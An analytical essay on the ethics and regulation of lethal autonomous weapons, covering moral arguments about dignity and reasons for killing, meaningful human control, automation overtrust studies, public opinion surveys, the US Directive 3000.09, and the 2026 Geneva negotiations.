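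Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied later that year that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. The crew that launches a cruise missile never sees the people the missile kills. If the officer's thinking before the launch is respectful enough, they argued, his thinking before he sends a robot should be too. They added that if a robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending it is an ordinary way of respecting those civilians.

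If soldiers would kill two of the villagers in the house with the rocket crew and a robot would kill only one, presumably few of the villagers would ask for the soldiers. A defender of the dignity argument can say that people put up with many indignities to stay alive, and that these are still indignities. That is true, but we then have to weigh the indignity against the lives saved, and the lives will usually matter more.

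The missile comparison also depends on what the officer has decided. He could think about who was inside a particular building before aiming at it, but if he told the depot robot to shoot armed people who pass the fence, nobody thought about the farmer. Nobody thinks about each person in a wood either when artillery shells it because enemy troops may be hiding there, so anyone who objects to the robot on this ground should also object to the shelling.

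### Killing for the right reasons

Besides their argument about codifying morality, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offered one that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Killing someone in war is at least partly wrong unless the killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting innocent people.
2. A machine can't act for reasons at all.
3. So something is wrong with every killing that a machine decides on, even when the target is lawful.

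They support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill members of a group he hates. He follows every rule and attacks only lawful targets. Most people would still rather send someone else who could do the job equally well. They also describe a soldier who feels nothing about killing, and suggest that a machine is more like him than like the racist.

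The racist disturbs us largely because of his hatred, which a robot doesn't have. The indifferent soldier is a better comparison, but he worries us partly because of what he might do when nobody is watching, and the argument assumes a robot that never makes a mistake. Someone could also say that the robot isn't the killer, just as a bullet isn't, since we ask about the reasons of the person who fired it.

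The same reply can be made to Sparrow and Heyns. All of these arguments assume a machine that is independent enough to take the decision away from the officer, but too limited to answer for it, respect anyone or have reasons. They become weaker the more an autonomous weapon resembles a tool with a known error rate. They are strongest against a machine that chooses its targets in ways its owners can't foresee, but that unpredictability is already a good reason not to use it.

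Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that acting without the right reasons counts against a killing. They accept that saving enough lives could outweigh this objection.

### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Kenneth Roth, former head of Human Rights Watch, gives a more practical reason in the opinion article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. In 2011 the Egyptian army made clear it would not fire on the protesters in Tahrir Square, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. Roth thinks Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had owned killer robots.

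One argument for leaving the decision to kill with people is that they can refuse. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters needs thousands of people to obey him, some of whom have relatives in the crowd, whereas with robots he needs only a few technicians. Unlike the arguments about blame and dignity, this one gets stronger as robots become more accurate and obedient, because that makes them more useful to such a ruler.

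Soldiers and police are an unreliable safeguard. In August 2013 Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people in Cairo when they broke up another protest. But the safeguard is still worth keeping in a peaceful country, which loses little by not having robots that can shoot its citizens on their own. A manufacturer could program the robots not to shoot citizens, but the government that owns them could have that restriction removed, much as Vanderelst and Winfield reversed their robot's ethics by changing one line of code.

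Remote-controlled drones also reduce the number of people a ruler needs, so keeping a human operator would protect protesters only in part.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Arkin claims only that a robot could eventually break the law of war less often than soldiers do, not that it would be a good moral agent. A robot has no life of its own to protect and feels no anger or fear. Arkin also argues that it could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that led the crew of the Vincennes to see an attack they expected. He adds that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report the soldiers' crimes.

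He relied on an anonymous survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, which an army mental health team carried out in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when there was no need. Troops who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to admit such mistreatment.

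Those figures are a serious problem for anyone who compares robots with an ideal soldier. If a machine would kill half as many innocent people as human soldiers do, keeping the decision with humans means accepting the additional deaths for the sake of a principle that the people who die didn't choose.

But the survey measured only how soldiers think and behave, so it can't show that a machine would do better. It also doesn't show how often soldiers kill people unlawfully, because the 10% had damaged property or hit someone. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini read Arkin's list of unsolved problems as an admission that, in many situations, foreseeable machines would do worse than a well-trained and conscientious soldier.

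Lack of emotion also has drawbacks. Human Rights Watch pointed out that compassion leads people to limit killing, and Scharre's team never considered shooting the girl with the goats. Many atrocities happen because commanders order them, and a robot without anger would still carry out such an order.

A fair test would start by showing soldiers and the machine the same scenes, including some with people trying to fool them, and having judges score the decisions without knowing who made them. The trial would have to be large, because a machine that wrongly shot one harmless person in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 scenes, each with one harmless person, without a mistake. The army could then run the software during real patrols with no power to fire, and record what it would have done. Some decisions still couldn't be scored, since nobody can find out whether a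 man the soldiers shot was about to surrender.

The test should include a third option, in which soldier and machine must both agree to fire. Suppose each alone would wrongly shoot 5% of harmless people and fail to shoot 5% of real attackers, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would shoot 0.25% of harmless people, but they would fail to shoot nearly 10% of attackers, a serious drawback when a guard's life is in danger. Still, much of the benefit Arkin hopes for would come from a machine that can stop an angry soldier from firing, and an army can have that without letting the machine decide to kill.

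### What a person needs to be in control

There are several ways to divide the decision between the robot and the guard:

| Arrangement | Before the robot fires | If the guard has fallen asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The guard presses a button | The robot doesn't fire |
| Veto | The guard has ten seconds to cancel | The robot fires |
| Limits set beforehand | An officer has fixed the area, the hours and the kinds of target | The robot fires within those limits |

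Governments disagree about whether the last arrangement is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair of the UN expert group asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the person involved in a decision to kill should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, be someone a court can hold to account, and be the one who makes the moral decision.

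The guard has to know who or what the robot is about to shoot, and what that identification is based on. Anews notes that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. Its operator knows the area and the kind of target, but a lot can change around a radar in that time.

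If a guard needs 30 seconds to examine each alarm, ten alarms an hour take him five minutes, but two hundred would take 100 minutes. He can't examine them all in the hour, so he has to start guessing.

To have the power to stop the attack, an officer needs a working radio link or switch, and his superiors must not punish him for using it. If his commander demands more targets every day, he may be afraid to use it.

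A person who lacks any of these may add nothing, and may even make the system look safer than it is. The twenty-second checks that officers described in the Lavender case are one example, and experiments suggest the same problem. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers aerial images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed most of their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's advice to about 50% after it. The volunteers weren't soldiers, and trained officers may be better at resisting bad advice. But the volunteers made their own judgments before hearing the robot's, which gave them more reason to trust themselves than an officer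 who sees the machine's answer first.

Language models could make the problem harder to notice. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that using them as agents for intelligence analysis and battle management poses a risk to human judgement that may be impossible to remove, because it shifts initiative and interpretation to the software. If an agent selects which reports to look up and how to summarise them, it may leave the officer who approves the strike with only one option to consider, even though the officer is free to choose.

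An army could test whether the people who approve its targets catch mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images, and an army could similarly add known civilians to the list of proposed targets. An officer who approves 98 out of 100 of those civilians as targets is not controlling the weapon.

Sometimes a person can't help in time even with good information, such as when a missile will hit a ship in a few seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default, and would allow less in such cases only where states have agreed on an exception for that weapon and use. This is sensible because whoever wants an exception has to make the case for it.

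### How people judge killing by machines

Public opinion may matter legally as well as politically. The Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, covers cases that no specific rule addresses and refers to "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons fail this test, though it relied mainly on government statements.

At the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos explained in the question that these weapons, unlike current drones, choose and attack targets without human intervention. About three in five respondents opposed their use, and about one in five supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and roughly half said the weapons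 would be unaccountable.

These answers may support the arguments from dignity and responsibility less strongly than they seem to, because the question left out the alternative and whether the machines would kill more or fewer civilians. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, varied such details in two survey experiments with Americans in 2016. People became more willing to develop the weapons if other countries were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

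Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the reasons more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large American sample. Support depended heavily on whether people thought the machines made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about dignity made people more likely to object. Many people who say machines should never kill may therefore change their minds if they come to believe the machines are more accurate.

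Other experiments suggest that people care about more than accuracy. In nine studies that Bigman and Gray published in 2018, participants disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They thought machines could not fully think or feel. They were more accepting of machines that only gave advice.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people whether a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system should bomb a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, or cancel the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. Among participants who were comfortable judging a machine, more than 80% thought it should launch the missile, just as they did for the pilot. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently. The researchers' explanation is that people see a pilot, but not a machine, as part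 of a chain of command that can justify what he does.

None of these researchers asked people who live where the weapons would be used. A villager near the depot might care much more about the error rate than about whether a person makes the decision to kill, or might find a foreign machine at the gate insulting however rarely it made mistakes. The polls show that most people are uneasy about machines that kill on their own, but not that the public conscience forbids such machines.

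### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that anyone approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems that defend bases and ships against missiles under an operator's supervision are exempt. That exemption covers only systems that target objects, so a sentry that shoots people would need the review, though it could pass.

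The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the standard is flexible because what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down drones, for example, may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. This is reasonable, but the word "appropriate" gives outsiders little to check. The article warns that without stronger safeguards, such as a minimum review for each target, the standard could become a formality in a long war.

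Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the government then designated the company a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the military. That agreement reportedly bars using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Because the central requirement of the Pentagon's directive is appropriate judgement rather than human control, it isn't clear how many uses the clause excludes.

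### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group adopted by consensus a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument. Paragraph 25 keeps the December 2025 draft's test of whether a system can attack without human intervention. It specifies attacks that cause death and describes the weapons and technology as "operating together".

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Under the new, looser phrase, if the depot robot receives pictures from a traffic camera down the road, the camera might count as part of the weapon, and the army might have to include it in a legal review. The chair said the meaning hadn't changed, but Sari doubts it.

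Paragraph 36 deals with human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what the draft contained three days before the end:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- an assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission parameters;
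- a way to deactivate the weapon.

These measures would have given the guard much of what he needs, but several governments objected to the idea behind them. Varella reports that in March the United States had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The September compromise was "control and human judgment", where "human" applies only to the judgement.

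The last round of changes went further. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others had references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations removed. A person can hardly control a weapon if he can't predict what it will do. At a meeting the following week, the chair said the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But France said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying control.

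The text also now covers only the law of war, while the draft covered international law in general. The narrower wording leaves out Roth's case of a government using robots against its own protesters.

The treaty's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. But decisions under the treaty need consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, so the members settled for two more years of work. Anews reports that the expert group may recommend making the resulting instrument binding.

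The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and in August it had proposed prohibiting systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those weapons. Besides the risks to surrendering soldiers and from police use, the ICRC fears that criminals or armed groups would get hold of such weapons. It would also limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

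The ban would cover the depot robot if it decided for itself to shoot the walker, but it would not cover missile defences. Robots could still kill people, such as the crew of a tank they attack, but the ban would remove the hardest problems of recognition. The drawback is that it would prohibit an anti-personnel robot even if the robot proved more careful than soldiers. No army has yet shown that it has such a robot, and governments could change the rule if one did.

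### Why some governments oppose binding rules

Russia told the meeting in September that existing law applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Arkin hopes for this too, but Russia presented it as a fact and gave no evidence for it in its statement.

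The American position is more detailed. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates argue that the law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. They add that fixed standards would put armies that accept them at a disadvantage against enemies that don't. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines.

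The first of these arguments isn't enough, because a law can apply to a weapon without specifying how much a person must know before using it. Varella reports that Pakistan made a similar point in March, saying the test should be whether safeguards meet present needs, not whether the words already appear in the law. India worries that rules could stigmatise a technology that is still changing and hold back legitimate research. Careful drafting could address most of that worry, since the ICRC's ban covers weapons, not the image recognition they share with cars.

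The fear of being at a disadvantage is harder to answer. An army that makes its drones wait for an operator's approval will lose some of them when the enemy jams the radio, while drones that don't wait will get through. A treaty would help only if both sides kept to it, and cheating would be easy to hide because the same drone can wait for approval one day and not the next. Inspectors would have to examine its software to detect this, but Türkiye, which also opposes a binding treaty, said, according to the United Nations transcript, that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code.
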